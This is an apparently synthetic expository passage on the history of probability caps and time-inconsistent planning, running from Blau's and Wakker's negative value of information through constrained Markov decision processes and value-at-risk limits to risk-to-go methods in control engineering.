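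LaValle called Wakker's result profound. LaValle and a co-author had argued in 1986 that people who violate independence should settle their whole strategy at the start, but the two hadn't noticed that this was "tantamount to negative value of perfect information". The advice is also hard to follow because, without independence, a planner can't safely evaluate one part of a decision separately from the rest, so the table of strategies may have to cover every later choice and event that matters.

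Violating independence does not always make perfect information harmful. Schlee, in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, showed that its value is never negative for someone who satisfies a weak dominance axiom, and suggested that this weakens Wakker's objection to such preferences. In general, dominance means that a plan that does at least as well in every state is at least as good overall. Blau's retailer violates this condition. The retailer ranks ordering 10 above ordering 1 on busy days, but still prefers ordering 1 every day to ordering 10 on busy days and 1 on quiet days.

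### Giving up a premise

The simplest way to avoid Wakker's conclusion is to satisfy independence, which a planner can do by assigning a penalty to risk and giving up the guaranteed limit on it.

A planner can instead reject consequentialism. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended this for people whose preferences violate independence. Machina argued that when they have borne a risk and the bad outcome hasn't happened, they may treat the risk as something they have consumed rather than as irrelevant.

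For the shipping company, this means still counting the risk of the southern route after it learns that the cargo is going north. The southern route uses ½ × 15% = 7.5 of the original 10 percentage points. The remaining 2.5 points have to cover a branch with a probability of ½, so the northern trip may have a risk of up to 5%. Standard service exceeds that limit, so the company books express whether or not it knows the destination, and learning the destination does it no harm.

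This makes sense for a company that sends hundreds of cargoes and has promised that a certain share will arrive on time, just as it did for the shop that promised full shelves on nine days in ten. For a single cargo, the southern route seems an odd reason to pay twice as much for the northern one.

Dropping the premise about foresight helps less. A naive company would be glad to hear the destination, because it expects to book express and doesn't realise that it will change its mind. It then ends up with the 11.5% risk that it would have rejected on Monday. It can also be exploited. If it starts with a standard booking, it will pay a small fee on Monday to change to express, and after hearing "north" it will pay another to change back. Philosophers call this sort of trap a money pump, and Gustafsson (2022) argues that money-pump arguments can defend every axiom of expected-utility theory.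 A sophisticated company avoids the trap only because it foresees the second fee and so doesn't pay the first.

Wakker's argument assumes that the company can't fix its later choice in advance. If it could sign a contract on Monday to use express service if the cargo goes north, it could safely learn the destination. This is Strotz's precommitment, and it works only if the company can't get out of the contract.

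### When ignoring the evidence is not allowed

A result from July 2026 shows the problem more simply. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, studied decision-makers who can't settle on one probability distribution and so use a set of them. One rule for such people, Γ-maximin, ranks each option by its lowest expected benefit across the set. Iskandar proved that under this rule free information never has negative value if the available policies include those that take the same action whatever the signal is. If those policies are unavailable, the value can be negative.

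Iskandar's example amounts to a bet on two coins. A person sees the first coin but not the second, and can either bet that the two match, winning 1 if they do and losing 1 if they don't, or decline and get nothing. The person knows only that the coins either always match or always differ. Seeing the first coin gives no clue about which is true, so the sensible policy is always to decline, which guarantees 0. If the person has to respond to what they see, they must bet after heads and decline after tails, or the reverse. Either policy loses ½ on average if the coins always differ. Looking is therefore worth −½ to someone who has to act on what they see, and 0 to someone who can ignore it.

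The theorem is about sets of probabilities, but its reasoning also applies to caps. The retailer's cheapest policy is to order 1 unit whatever the forecast. An updated cap rules out this policy because ordering 1 unit is too risky after an alarm. In Iskandar's example the exclusion is assumed, whereas under an updated cap it follows from the rule.

Kelsey had come close to this point in 1989 with another medical example. A person may refuse a cancer test because a positive result would prevent them from buying health insurance. Kelsey thought this had no bearing on Wakker's argument, because the test takes away options, whereas information in Wakker's decision trees does not. An updated cap is more like the insurer's refusal to sell cover. The shipping company's problem is slightly different, because it could still book express after hearing "north" but won't want to. For a planner looking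 ahead, though, an option they know they won't take is as useless as a prohibited one.

Iskandar remarks that analysts who decide which research to fund are always free not to act on inconclusive evidence, so information can't hurt them in this way. A planner under an updated cap doesn't have that freedom.

### Whether this condemns caps

By the end of the 1980s it was clear that Blau's effect was real and that an updated cap could produce it, but less clear what this implied for the use of caps. Wakker wanted decision theories to guarantee that free information is always welcome, and an updated cap fails that standard. But someone who thinks a cap is reasonable can conclude that it is also reasonable to refuse information that would raise the cost of meeting it. This conclusion is easier to accept for the retailer's accounts than for a safety rule, where the refused information could have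 prevented the harm the rule is meant to limit.

Lorenz and colleagues think a cap can be a satisfactory and intuitive rule if planners can safely neglect learning. That may be because planners will learn little, or because nobody needs to know what the information is worth and planners can easily adjust their decisions when it arrives. Engineers continued to use the method, and in 1993, nearly twenty years after Blau's note, researchers were applying it to the clean-up of polluted aquifers and the management of air quality.

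## 1989 to 2012: constrained Markov decision processes and Haviv's reversal

The dispute over Blau's example was mostly about refusing information. Researchers studying long sequences of decisions encountered the other problem, abandoning a plan, in a model called a constrained Markov decision process.

### The model

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a reward for each action, and the probability of each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the process got there. The planner looks for a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes the constrained version as the same thing with several reward functions, one of which sets the objective while the others restrict the policies. With a single restriction, the problem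 is

maximise E[Σ r(s, a)] subject to E[Σ c(s, a)] ≤ Q

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, c(s, a) is a cost that the planner wants to limit, and Q is the limit.

A probability cap is a special case. Let the cost be 1 at the step where the failure happens and 0 at every other step. If the failure can happen only once, the total cost of any run is 1 or 0, and its expected value is

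1 × P(failure) + 0 × P(no failure) = P(failure)

If the failure can happen more than once, the state has to include whether it has already happened. *On reachability of Markov chains* (2018) splits each state x into two, (x, 0) before the first failure and (x, 1) after it. Counting only the move from 0 to 1 then ensures that repeated failures count once.

Many of these models run forever, so researchers often replace the totals with long-run averages per step. The average cost is then the share of time that the process spends in bad states. A probability cap fits this version too. When failure leads to a permanent state where each step costs 1, the average cost of a run is 1 if it ever fails and 0 otherwise.

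In the long run, such a process settles into a group of states that it never leaves, called a chain. If each policy can lead to only one chain, the long-run average under that policy is the same from every starting point. A policy that satisfies the limit at the start then satisfies it everywhere, so no reversal can occur. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, a note from the early 1970s, extended the solution methods to "multichain" processes, which can settle into different chains. A cap on a permanent failure normally involves a multichain process, because failed runs and permanently safe runs end up in different chains.

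### Two wells

Moshe Haviv proved in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that the only optimal policy for a multichain process with a limit on expected frequencies can violate Bellman's principle of optimality. Chong and colleagues restate his example with letters for the states, but a water company makes it easier to follow.

The company is drilling a well and wants its water to fail a purity test on at most 12.5% of days. There is a 50% chance that the well will hit a contaminated layer. The water will then fail on 20% of days, whatever the company does. Otherwise the well will be good, and the company can choose between two treatments:

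- slow treatment, with a reward of 10 and failures on 5% of days
- fast treatment, with a reward of 20 and failures on 10% of days

Before drilling, the expected share of bad days is

slow: ½ × 20% + ½ × 5% = 12.5%

fast: ½ × 20% + ½ × 10% = 15%

Only slow treatment satisfies the limit. It does so with nothing to spare, so the company can't even plan to use fast treatment occasionally.

Suppose the well is good. A company that starts from this point with the same 12.5% limit is allowed to use fast treatment, which fails on only 10% of days and earns twice as much. The company that planned slow treatment therefore changes its mind when it reaches this point, even though its plan already accounted for everything it has learned.

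The ferry operator who reapplied the cap after an all-clear became more cautious than planned, but the water company becomes less cautious, because the outcome it avoided would have used more than its share of the allowance. If the company always switches to fast treatment when the well is good, its expected share of bad days is 15%, a level it had ruled out before drilling.

Haviv thought that fast treatment was intuitively the right choice at a good well and that the form of the constraint was at fault. Shapiro's definition of time consistency supports this view, since the company now knows that the contaminated-well scenario cannot happen.

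### A limit that changes along the way

Chong and colleagues answer that a form of Bellman's principle survives if the limit changes from state to state. The new limit follows from the old one by simple algebra. Suppose the original plan reaches state y with probability p(y), and let W(y) be the expected share of bad days from then on. For every other state z that the plan might reach instead, let W*(z) be the share of bad days if the company follows the plan there. The limit at the start is

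p(y) W(y) + Σ p(z) W*(z) ≤ Q

where the sum runs over the other states. Keeping the plan fixed on those branches and solving for W(y) gives the residual limit:

W(y) ≤ [Q − Σ p(z) W*(z)] / p(y)

For the good well, this is (12.5% − ½ × 20%)/½ = 5%. It allows slow treatment and rules out fast treatment, as the original plan did.

The rest of an optimal plan is always optimal under its residual limit, because the company could have put any better continuation within that limit into the original plan. Bellman's principle holds without a cap for the same reason. The residual limit is the remaining risk budget that kept the shipping company on express service, and by coincidence it was also 5%.

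The same answer has a version in terms of prices. Suppose the company has no cap but subtracts λ times the share of bad days from its reward. At a good well, it prefers slow treatment if

10 − 0.05λ > 20 − 0.10λ

which means λ > 200. As with the shipping company, the condition is the same before drilling, because the 50% chance that the choice will matter halves both differences.

Mathematicians call such a price a Lagrange multiplier, and Chong and colleagues point out that the same multiplier holds at every state the plan can reach. The company reverses its plan because it applies the 12.5% limit afresh at the good well. Neither treatment reaches the limit there, so it no longer affects the choice, and the implied price on risk falls from at least 200 to zero.

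This explains the reversal, but it is less clear that it justifies sticking to the plan. Chong and colleagues suspect their answer would not have satisfied Haviv. At a good well, the company must accept slow treatment and half the reward because of what would have happened at a contaminated one.

### Squander or save

Chong and colleagues give a second example in which a changing limit looks worse. A person has a small probability ε of winning a lottery, and wants the chance of going broke before retirement to be at most 30%. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, use the same example with these numbers:

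| Outcome and choice | Enjoyment of life | Chance of going broke |
|---|---|---|
| Win and squander | 50 | 100% |
| Win and save | 30 | 5% |
| Lose and buy a yacht | 20 | 40% |
| Lose and save | 10 | 20% |

The person will almost certainly lose, so buying a yacht after losing would break the 30% cap. If the person plans to save after losing, the residual limit after a win is

[0.3 − 0.2(1 − ε)] / ε = 0.2 + 0.1/ε

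If ε is 0.1, this is 120%. If ε is one in a million, it is about ten million per cent. Since no probability exceeds 100%, the winner may do anything. Squandering is no safer after a win, but the cap permits it because a win was so unlikely that going broke afterwards adds almost nothing to the total probability of going broke.

Chong and colleagues write that squandering is optimal for ε < 1/11. That is true, but their formula implies a higher threshold. It lets the winner exceed the original 30% limit by 0.1(1/ε − 1). Certain bankruptcy exceeds that limit by 0.7, so the residual limit reaches 100% at ε = 1/8, and squandering is allowed for any ε up to that value. At ε = 1/11 the formula gives an excess of 1, which is more than the 0.7 needed.

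Chow and Pavone set ε at 0.1 and use a method that carries a changing limit forward from stage to stage. They report that the best consistent plan is to save whether or not the person wins, for an expected enjoyment of 12. But squandering after a win and saving after a loss gives a total risk of

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%

which is within the cap, and an expected enjoyment of 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. So the plan to save in both cases is not optimal under their own constraint. A method that keeps plans consistent by changing the limit should recommend squandering here.

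The winner gets such a large allowance partly because the person can't buy part of a yacht. After a loss, a yacht adds 10 to enjoyment and 20 percentage points to the risk, or 0.5 enjoyment per point. After a win, squandering adds 20 to enjoyment and 95 points to the risk, or about 0.21 per point. The loser would make better use of the spare risk, but there isn't enough of it for a yacht. If the person could leave the purchase to chance, the best plan with ε = 0.1 would be to save after winning and, after losing, to buy a yacht with a probability of about 64%, for an expected enjoyment of about 17.8. The residual limit after a win would then be only 5%, so the winner could not squander.

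This also limits the result about prices. No single price on risk produces the plan to squander after winning and save after losing, because the winner squanders only if the price is below about 21 and the loser forgoes the yacht only if it is above 50. At a price of 50, the winner saves and the loser is indifferent, which fits the plan that leaves the yacht to chance. In general, the planner may need to randomise for one price to hold everywhere. The cap then recommends deciding by lot whether to double one's chance of going broke, which few people would want to do.

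### When resetting the limit is a sure loss

*Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems* (Osogami and Morimura, 2012) gives an example of a traveller who only loses time, whereas a water company that resets its cap at least earns more. The traveller limits a risk measure that weights long delays heavily, but a 5% cap on the chance of travelling for more than 150 minutes leads to the same choices.

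The traveller wants to get from A to C as quickly as possible on average. Traffic is normal with a probability of 80% and busy otherwise. The route through B takes 60 minutes in normal traffic and 120 in busy traffic, for an average of 72. The traveller can instead drive to another junction, B′, and find out there what the traffic is like. There are two ways to continue from B′:

- a detour through B, for a total of 65 minutes in normal traffic and 125 in busy traffic
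- a direct road, for a total of 70 minutes in normal traffic; in busy traffic the total is 80 minutes with a probability of 80% and 160 minutes otherwise

The best plan at departure is to go to B′, then take the detour if traffic is normal and the direct road if it is busy. This takes 71.2 minutes on average, and the chance of a journey over 150 minutes is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

But if the traveller reaches B′ and finds busy traffic, the chance of a long delay on the direct road is 20%. A traveller who applies the 5% cap again at that point has to take the detour. Since the detour is also best in normal traffic, this traveller always goes from A to B′ to B to C and averages 77 minutes. That route takes five minutes longer than going straight to B, whatever the traffic. A resolute traveller keeps to the plan and averages 71.2 minutes, while a sophisticated one foresees the problem, drives straight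 to B and takes 72.

Osogami and Morimura blame the constraint, because a plan can satisfy it at departure and violate it later. They look for constraints that a plan, once it satisfies them, will continue to satisfy whatever the traveller learns. A limit on the longest possible journey is one such constraint, since news about traffic can rule out some journey times but can't add longer ones. The water company's limit is not, because slow treatment satisfies it before drilling but exceeds it if the well turns out to be contaminated.

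### Limits that hold on every path

Haviv recommended a constraint of this more robust kind, the sample-path constraint that Keith Ross and Ravi Varadarajan had studied in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989). A policy satisfies it if the long-run average cost is within the limit with probability one, not just on average over all possible runs.

Suppose a company has one treatment that never fails and a cheaper one that fails on 25% of days. If it tossed a coin on the first day to choose a treatment and used that treatment forever, the expected share of bad days would be 12.5%, but the actual share would be either 0% or 25%. If it instead alternated between the treatments, the share would be 12.5% on every run. A 12.5% limit on the expected share allows both policies, but a sample-path limit, which applies to the actual share on every run, allows only alternating.

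Ross and Varadarajan found that expected and sample-path limits are equivalent for some classes of process but lead to different solutions in many others. They also had a practical reason to prefer sample-path limits. They proved that, under such a limit, a communicating process, where the planner can get from any state to any other, has a nearly optimal policy that is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state. With an expected limit, there may be no such policy. Their *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991) extended the result to processes that can settle into different chains, by analysing the chains separately from the states that the process only passes through. Both results assume that at least one policy satisfies the limit.

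A sample-path limit prevents reversals because a policy satisfies it at the start if and only if it satisfies it at every state the policy can reach. In the lottery example, Chong and colleagues treat the chance of going broke as a share of time spent in bad states, so the limit forbids anything above 30% whether the person wins or loses. The winner may not squander the money, the loser may not buy a yacht, and both save. In another version of their example, buying a yacht keeps a winner within the limit but not a loser, so only the winner may buy one, which seems to reflect much better what the person can afford.

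It does not work for the two wells. A contaminated well fails on 20% of days whatever the company does, so half of all runs break a 12.5% limit and the company has no permissible plan. Haviv noticed this but offered no solution. The theorems of Ross and Varadarajan don't help, because they assume that a permissible plan exists. Even if only one well in a million were contaminated, no plan would satisfy the limit with probability one. The company could raise the limit to 20%, but the limit would then have no effect on the choice of treatment at a good well.

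Eisner, Kaplan and Soden had found the same dead end with the updated cap. The two cases are alike because, once a process has settled into a chain, a limit on every path has much the same effect as a limit that the planner reapplies after learning which chain it is.

Sample-path limits have a further problem when the bad outcome is a single disaster rather than a recurring bad day. The limited quantity is then 1 in a run where the disaster happens and 0 in any other run. Any limit below 1 requires the disaster to have zero probability, so a 12.5% limit and a 0.1% limit both prohibit any risk of it. Sample-path limits are useful for quantities such as the share of days on which water fails a test, but they can't express a small tolerance for a one-time failure.

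### Constraining only what a decision can affect

Chong and colleagues end by arguing instead that a constraint should apply only to the consequences of decisions. No choice of treatment affects whether the well is contaminated or what happens if it is, so the company should apply the 12.5% limit only to a good well. Fast treatment then satisfies the limit both before and after drilling, and there is no reversal. This agrees with Haviv's intuition about the right choice.

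The company gives up the original guarantee, however, because the expected share of bad days is now 15%. Whether this matters depends on why it chose 12.5%. If the number was a standard for operating a treatment plant, it makes sense to judge only what the plant can do. But if the company had promised customers that the water would fail on no more than 12.5% of days on average, those customers have no reason to care which failures were avoidable. Slow treatment at a good well was the company's only way of offsetting the risk of a bad one.

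What a decision can affect also depends on when the company makes it. Suppose the company can choose where to drill, and a cheaper site raises the chance of contamination from 50% to 90%. If the limit covers only the treatment of good wells, it gives the company no reason to avoid the cheaper site, although the expected share of bad days there would be

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 19%

Chong and colleagues say their argument still holds if the planner can influence the chance of entering the bad chain, because the later choice of treatment can't affect that chance. That is true of the treatment, but the choice of site needs a limit too. A limit on all the consequences of choosing a site would cover both the contaminated wells and the treatment of the good ones. It would therefore be a whole-plan cap again, and a company that struck a good well would have the same reason to abandon its plan.

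## 1999 to 2010: value-at-risk limits in finance

In finance, the usual probability cap is a limit on value-at-risk, or VaR. A portfolio's VaR is the loss it has only a given small probability of exceeding over a given period. If a fund has a 5% chance of losing more than 10 million in the next year, its one-year VaR at the 5% level is 10 million. Use of the measure spread quickly in the 1990s. From January 1998 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, let large banks use it to decide how much capital to hold against market losses.

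Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, show how a limit on VaR becomes a cap. Let W₀ be an investor's wealth now, W their wealth at the end of the period and F a floor. Requiring the VaR at level α to be at most W₀ − F is the same as requiring

P(W < F) ≤ α

so the bad outcome is finishing below the floor. Climate economists later noticed that a warming target with a permitted chance of failure has the same form.

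### The cheapest way to comply

Basak and Shapiro's investor trades stocks and a riskless bond continuously until a fixed date and maximises the expected utility of final wealth. The cap applies once, at the outset. The market is complete, meaning the investor can buy any pattern of payoffs across the possible future states of the economy. A payoff in a crash is expensive relative to its probability, because people need money most then.

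In an example with three states, an investor starts with 100, utility is the logarithm of final wealth, and the cap allows a 5% chance of finishing below 90.

| State | Probability | Price today of 1 paid in that state | Final wealth, no limit | Final wealth, VaR limit | Final wealth, floor in every state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 0.80 | 112.5 | 111.3 | 102.5 |
| Slump | 5% | 0.067 | 75 | 90 | 90 |
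| Crash | 5% | 0.133 | 37.5 | 37.1 | 90 |

With no limit, the investor has a 10% chance of finishing below 90, which happens in both the slump and the crash. To meet the cap, the investor must protect against one of them. The two are equally likely and count equally toward the cap, but protection against the slump costs half as much, so the investor buys that. The investor pays for it partly by giving up wealth in the crash, where it falls from 37.5 to 37.1.

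In the general case, too, the investor leaves the worst states uninsured, up to a total probability of exactly α, and fully insures the moderately bad ones. The retailer followed the same logic in leaving the shelf empty on busy days. The investor's wealth and taste for risk do not affect which states go uninsured.

For a standard family of utility functions, Basak and Shapiro proved that an investor under the limit has expected losses in the worst states at least as large as those of an investor with no limit. In their numerical cases, these losses were 1% to 10% larger. The increase is small, but regulators adopted the rule to prevent large losses. The cap also changes how the investor trades near the boundary between the insured and uninsured states, where final wealth will be either the floor or something much lower. There, the investor holds more stock than an unconstrained one would,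 in the hope of reaching the floor.

As a remedy, Basak and Shapiro proposed limiting the expected size of losses below the floor, valued at today's prices, instead of their probability. An investor under this limit partly insures against the worst states and loses less there than an unconstrained investor. In many of their more realistic cases, the losses under the VaR limit were between two and ten times as large.

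Suppose news arrives halfway through the period that the good state can no longer occur. The slump and the crash are then equally likely, so the plan has a 50% chance of finishing below 90. An investor who applied the 5% limit again would need 90 in both states. That costs 90, but the portfolio is by then worth only about 55, so no available plan meets the limit. To be sure of meeting it at both dates, the investor would have had to insure both bad states from the beginning, as in the last column of the table, and give up about 9 in the good state.

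The investor's behavior therefore depends on a further assumption, such as whether they can commit to the first plan, as Armstrong, Brigo and Tse note in *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* (2020).

### Recalculating the limit

Trading desks recalculate their VaR at least daily. In *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008) included this recalculation in their model and found, contrary to earlier work, that a trader under a VaR limit always takes less risk than an unconstrained one and is less likely to suffer extreme losses. In their working paper, they called the earlier conclusions "incorrect" if the limit is recalculated with current information. In the published abstract, they wrote more mildly that the earlier concerns "do not apply".

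The result depends on how the model measures risk. Pirvu and Žitković (2007) explain in *Maximizing the Growth Rate under Risk Constraints* that the model looks only a short time ahead and assumes that the trader will keep the same proportion of wealth in each asset until then. For example, a stock's ten-day return might have a standard deviation of 4%, and the trader might be allowed at most a 1% chance of losing more than 5% of wealth over those ten days. If returns follow a bell curve and the small average gain is ignored, the loss that has a 1% chance of being exceeded is 2.33 standard deviations, or 9.3% of the amount invested. The trader may then put at most 5/9.3, or about 54%, of wealth into the stock.

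The cap on probability thus becomes a cap on position size. A trader who wanted to hold 80% in stock has to cut back to 54%, and cannot build up the large position that Basak and Shapiro's investor takes near the boundary. The trader also has no reason to abandon the plan, because each day's limit concerns only that day's position, whatever might have happened on other branches, and the trader knew from the start that it would apply every day. Because the limit counts losses from current wealth, the trader can always satisfy it by moving everything into the riskless bond.

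Basak and Shapiro mention that they also studied a limit applied repeatedly and the optimal policy kept the same structure, so repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. It also matters that Cuoco and colleagues measure the risk of the position as it stands, whereas Basak and Shapiro's investor complies through a plan for trading up to the date when the limit applies.

In exchange, the trader gives up the original guarantee. If the days are independent, a 1% chance of exceeding the limit each day means a 92% chance of exceeding it at least once in 250 trading days.

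The model also leaves out the kind of news that caused trouble for Blau's planner. Cuoco and colleagues assume that average returns and volatility never change, so past prices don't help predict the next ten days, and nothing the trader learns can change the proportion of wealth the cap allows. Pirvu and Žitković let market conditions vary, which makes the permitted position vary too, and information can then hurt. For example, a trade of fixed size might gain 1 in a normal month and lose 20 in a crash, with a 1% cap on the chance of a crash. In half of all months that chance is 0.2%, and in the other half it is 1.6%. A trader who cannot tell the months apart faces a 0.9% risk, makes the trade every month and earns 0.81 a month on average. A trader who can tell them apart has to skip the riskier months, even though the trade is still profitable on average in them, and earns only 0.48.

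A separate difficulty is that traders who share in the profits but can walk away from a disaster may care little how large an extreme loss is. Armstrong and Brigo had earlier found that a VaR limit applied once does not restrain such a trader, who can satisfy it with bets that usually pay a little and very rarely lose an enormous amount. Armstrong and colleagues found that a recalculated limit does restrain the trader if it is strict enough relative to the returns on offer. They argue that it can still fail when the trader has access to derivatives, because the trader can keep renewing such bets while complying at every moment.

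### What makes a risk measure consistent

Other researchers asked which ways of measuring risk give compatible answers at different dates. In *Coherent multiperiod risk adjusted values and Bellman's principle*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2007) assign each position a risk-adjusted value, which is the most that can be subtracted from the position while keeping it acceptable. A position is acceptable if this value is not negative. A measure is time-consistent if, whenever one position's risk-adjusted value will be at least as high as another's tomorrow whatever happens, it is also at least as high today. In particular, a position that is certain to be acceptable tomorrow must be acceptable today.

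The measures in the paper take the lowest expected value over a set of probability models. Artzner and colleagues proved that such a measure is consistent exactly when, for any two models in the set, the set also includes the model that follows the first until some date and the second from then on. They also proved that consistency is equivalent to Bellman's principle applied to risk, which means being able to work backwards, treating tomorrow's risk-adjusted value as if it were tomorrow's payoff.

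Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, applied the idea to decisions instead of positions. (This is Alexander Shapiro, whose definition of time consistency supported Haviv's view, not Basak's co-author.) The investor who learns that the good state is out of reach and still sticks to the plan violates that definition. The choice then depends on a state that can no longer happen, because leaving the crash uninsured was permissible only because the good state had a 90% chance.

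VaR passes one part of Artzner and colleagues' test. If the chance of a loss above some fixed amount is at most 5% after every possible piece of news, it is at most 5% today, because today's chance is the average of the later ones. Likewise, a position that would be unacceptable after every piece of news is unacceptable now. VaR fails when it is used to rank positions. In the following tree, good and bad news are equally likely, and neither position loses anything after good news.

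| Position | 5% VaR after bad news | 5% VaR after good news | 5% VaR today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to lose 5 after bad news | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6% chance of losing 100 after bad news | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The first position is better after bad news and no worse after good news, yet it has the higher VaR today. The second has only a 3% chance of any loss as seen from today, so its VaR is zero. A bank with a VaR limit of 4 would accept only the second position, although after bad news that position's VaR would be twenty times the first's. A position can thus be acceptable today and unacceptable at a later stage, as with the plan for the crash.

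### Whether expected shortfall is better

Expected shortfall, also called tail value-at-risk, is the average loss in the worst α of cases. It later replaced VaR in the Basel rules for market risk. Expected shortfall is higher when a crash would lose 100 rather than 10, while VaR can be the same in both cases. But expected shortfall fails the part of the consistency test that VaR passes.

Artzner and colleagues give an example with six equally likely outcomes, three after each of two pieces of news, and average the worst two thirds of them:

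- after the first piece of news, the outcomes are −10, 12 and 14, and the worst two average 1
- after the second, they are −20, 22 and 22, and the worst two average 1
- today, the worst four of the six are −20, −10, 12 and 14, which average −1

The position is acceptable tomorrow whatever the news, but not today. Tomorrow's calculation after the second piece of news must include a 22, while today's can leave out both 22s and include the 14 instead. Cuoco and colleagues show that, in their model, any limit on expected shortfall has an equivalent VaR limit, so it hardly matters which measure the bank uses. With normally distributed returns, for example, the worst 1% of losses average 2.67 standard deviations, so limiting that average to 5.7% of wealth permits the same positions as limiting the 1% VaR to 5%.

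### Which measures pass

VaR and expected shortfall depend only on the probabilities of different gains and losses, not on when news arrives or which events cause them. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, found all the time-consistent measures of this kind, under mild technical conditions. If adding a sure amount of cash reduces risk by that amount, and any possible loss with no offsetting gain counts as some risk, the only ones are the entropic measures

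ρ = (1/γ) ln E[exp(γ × loss)]

where γ sets the degree of caution. As γ approaches zero the measure becomes the expected loss, and as γ grows without limit it becomes the worst possible loss. Those two extremes are the only ones that also double when the position doubles. Without the condition on cash, a companion theorem leaves only expected utility, expressed as the sure amount that would be equally good.

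The theorem rules out expected shortfall. It doesn't strictly apply to VaR, because a 3% chance of loss doesn't affect VaR at the 5% level, but the tree with two positions shows that VaR fails anyway.

One way to avoid time inconsistency is to let the measure depend on when news arrives. Cheridito and Kupper (2010), in *Composition of Time-Consistent Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures in Discrete Time*, showed that every time-consistent measure in discrete time is a chain of one-step measures. Expected shortfall applied one step at a time gives the position with six outcomes a value of 1 today, since it will be worth 1 after either piece of news. But the same six outcomes could get a different value if the news grouped them differently, which is hard to explain to a regulator who cares only about how much the bank might lose.

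The theorem does not guarantee consistent plans when a consistent measure is used as a limit. Haviv's water company had a limit on the expected share of bad days, and it reversed its plan even though an expectation is one of the measures that pass. For any finite γ, today's risk is a kind of average of the later risks, so it can be within the limit while the risk after bad news exceeds it. An investor who ranks plans by an entropic measure avoids this problem but has no cap on the probability of a loss. Among the entropic measures, only the worst possible loss gives a limit that any plan meeting it today is sure to meet later. In the example with three states, that limit requires holding the floor of 90 even in the crash.

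## 2010 to 2026: formulations that keep plans consistent

A limit on the worst possible loss suits an investor who can buy a riskless bond, but robots and power grids can't operate without some chance of failure. From about 2010, control engineers looked for ways to allow some chance of failure without leading the planner to abandon the plan later.

A method of this kind could have three separate benefits: the planner carries out the first plan, every later stage stays within the original cap, and free information never makes the planner worse off. Calling a method time-consistent means only that it has the first benefit.

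### Remembering the original probabilities

*Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues, 2010) traced the reversals to what the planner remembers. Without a cap, the planner needs to know only the current state, because the best action in one state doesn't depend on how likely the other states are.

A cap changes this. As in a constrained Markov decision process, they write the cap as a limit on the average of a variable that is 1 if the bad outcome happens and 0 otherwise. The average is still a weighted sum, but a plan has its ordinary cost if the average is within the cap and an infinite cost if it isn't. The planner's options in one state therefore depend on how likely the other states are.

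Carpentier and colleagues restore consistency by letting the plan depend on the probability distribution of the state as well as the state itself. Before drilling, the water company has a 50% chance of striking a good well and a 50% chance of striking a contaminated one. The best rule for that distribution is slow treatment at a good well. If the company were certain of a good well, the best rule would be fast treatment. It reverses its plan because it switches from the first distribution to the second when it strikes a good well.

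The new scheme is a mathematical version of resolute planning. The company works out in advance how the distribution will develop, and observations don't change it. Even if its well is good, the company keeps using the 50% probability of contamination it assigned before drilling, so it keeps to slow treatment.

This approach requires a lot of computation because the planner needs a rule for each probability distribution over the possible states. With ten states and probabilities rounded to whole percentages, there are already more than four trillion distributions. A continuous quantity such as a water level has infinitely many. Carpentier and colleagues call their equation "rather conceptual" and say that nobody can solve it in practice.

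### Risk-to-go

One number, the remaining risk budget, can often replace the distribution. Chow and Pavone call this allowance the risk-to-go. They treat it as part of the state, and at each stage the planner chooses both an action and a way of dividing the allowance among the states that might follow. If the limit is on expected cost, the recursion is

V(x, r) = max { reward(x, a) + E[V(x′, r′(x′))] }

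subject to risk(x, a) + E[r′(x′)] ≤ r

V(x, r) is the best expected reward from state x with allowance r, and r′(x′) is the allowance the planner assigns to the next state x′. The planner maximizes over actions and ways of dividing the allowance among next states. Bellman's principle holds again because two planners in the same state with the same allowance face the same problem, whatever happened before.

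Chow and Pavone also give a formula for the allowance along an optimal plan:

new allowance = old allowance + risk of the plan from the new state − risk of the plan from the old state

For the good well, this gives 12.5% + 5% − 12.5% = 5%, the same as the residual limit. In the lottery example, the best plan is to squander after a win and save after a loss, with a total risk of 28% under a 30% cap. The formula gives a winner 30% + 100% − 28% = 102% and a loser 30% + 20% − 28% = 22%. Their probability-weighted average is 30%, but the winner's limit exceeds 100%, so it allows anything. The formula needs the optimal plan as an input, so it shows why the plan remains optimal but doesn't help to find it. To find the plan, the planner has to solve the recursion for every possible allowance, which takes much less work than covering every distribution but is still demanding.

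A limit of 102% is not a probability. Huynh, Kogan and Frazzoli (2013), in *A Martingale Approach and Time-Consistent Sampling-based Algorithms for Risk Management*, had already found a version without this oddity, for robots that move among obstacles under a cap on the chance of a collision. Their allowance q is a martingale, a quantity whose expected later value always equals its present one. It starts at the cap, stays between 0 and 1, and must equal 1 at the end of any run that fails. The cap follows in one line:

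P(failure) ≤ E[q at the end] = q at the start = cap

The converse also holds. Given any plan that satisfies the cap, the planner can set q to the current probability of failure plus the part of the cap the plan leaves unused. If q reaches 1, the planner can hold it there, and the robot may then ignore the risk constraint.

Huynh and colleagues motivate their method by saying that a robot should demand more safety among obstacles than in open space, but their mathematics can require the opposite. If noise pushes the robot into a place where even the most careful route has a 10% chance of collision, q must be at least 10% there, however small the original cap was. q must then be lower somewhere else to keep the average right. Their algorithm explores randomly sampled states and allowances, and the probability that its plan satisfies the cap is guaranteed only to approach one as the number of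 samples grows. This guarantees little about a plan that a robot computes in a few seconds.

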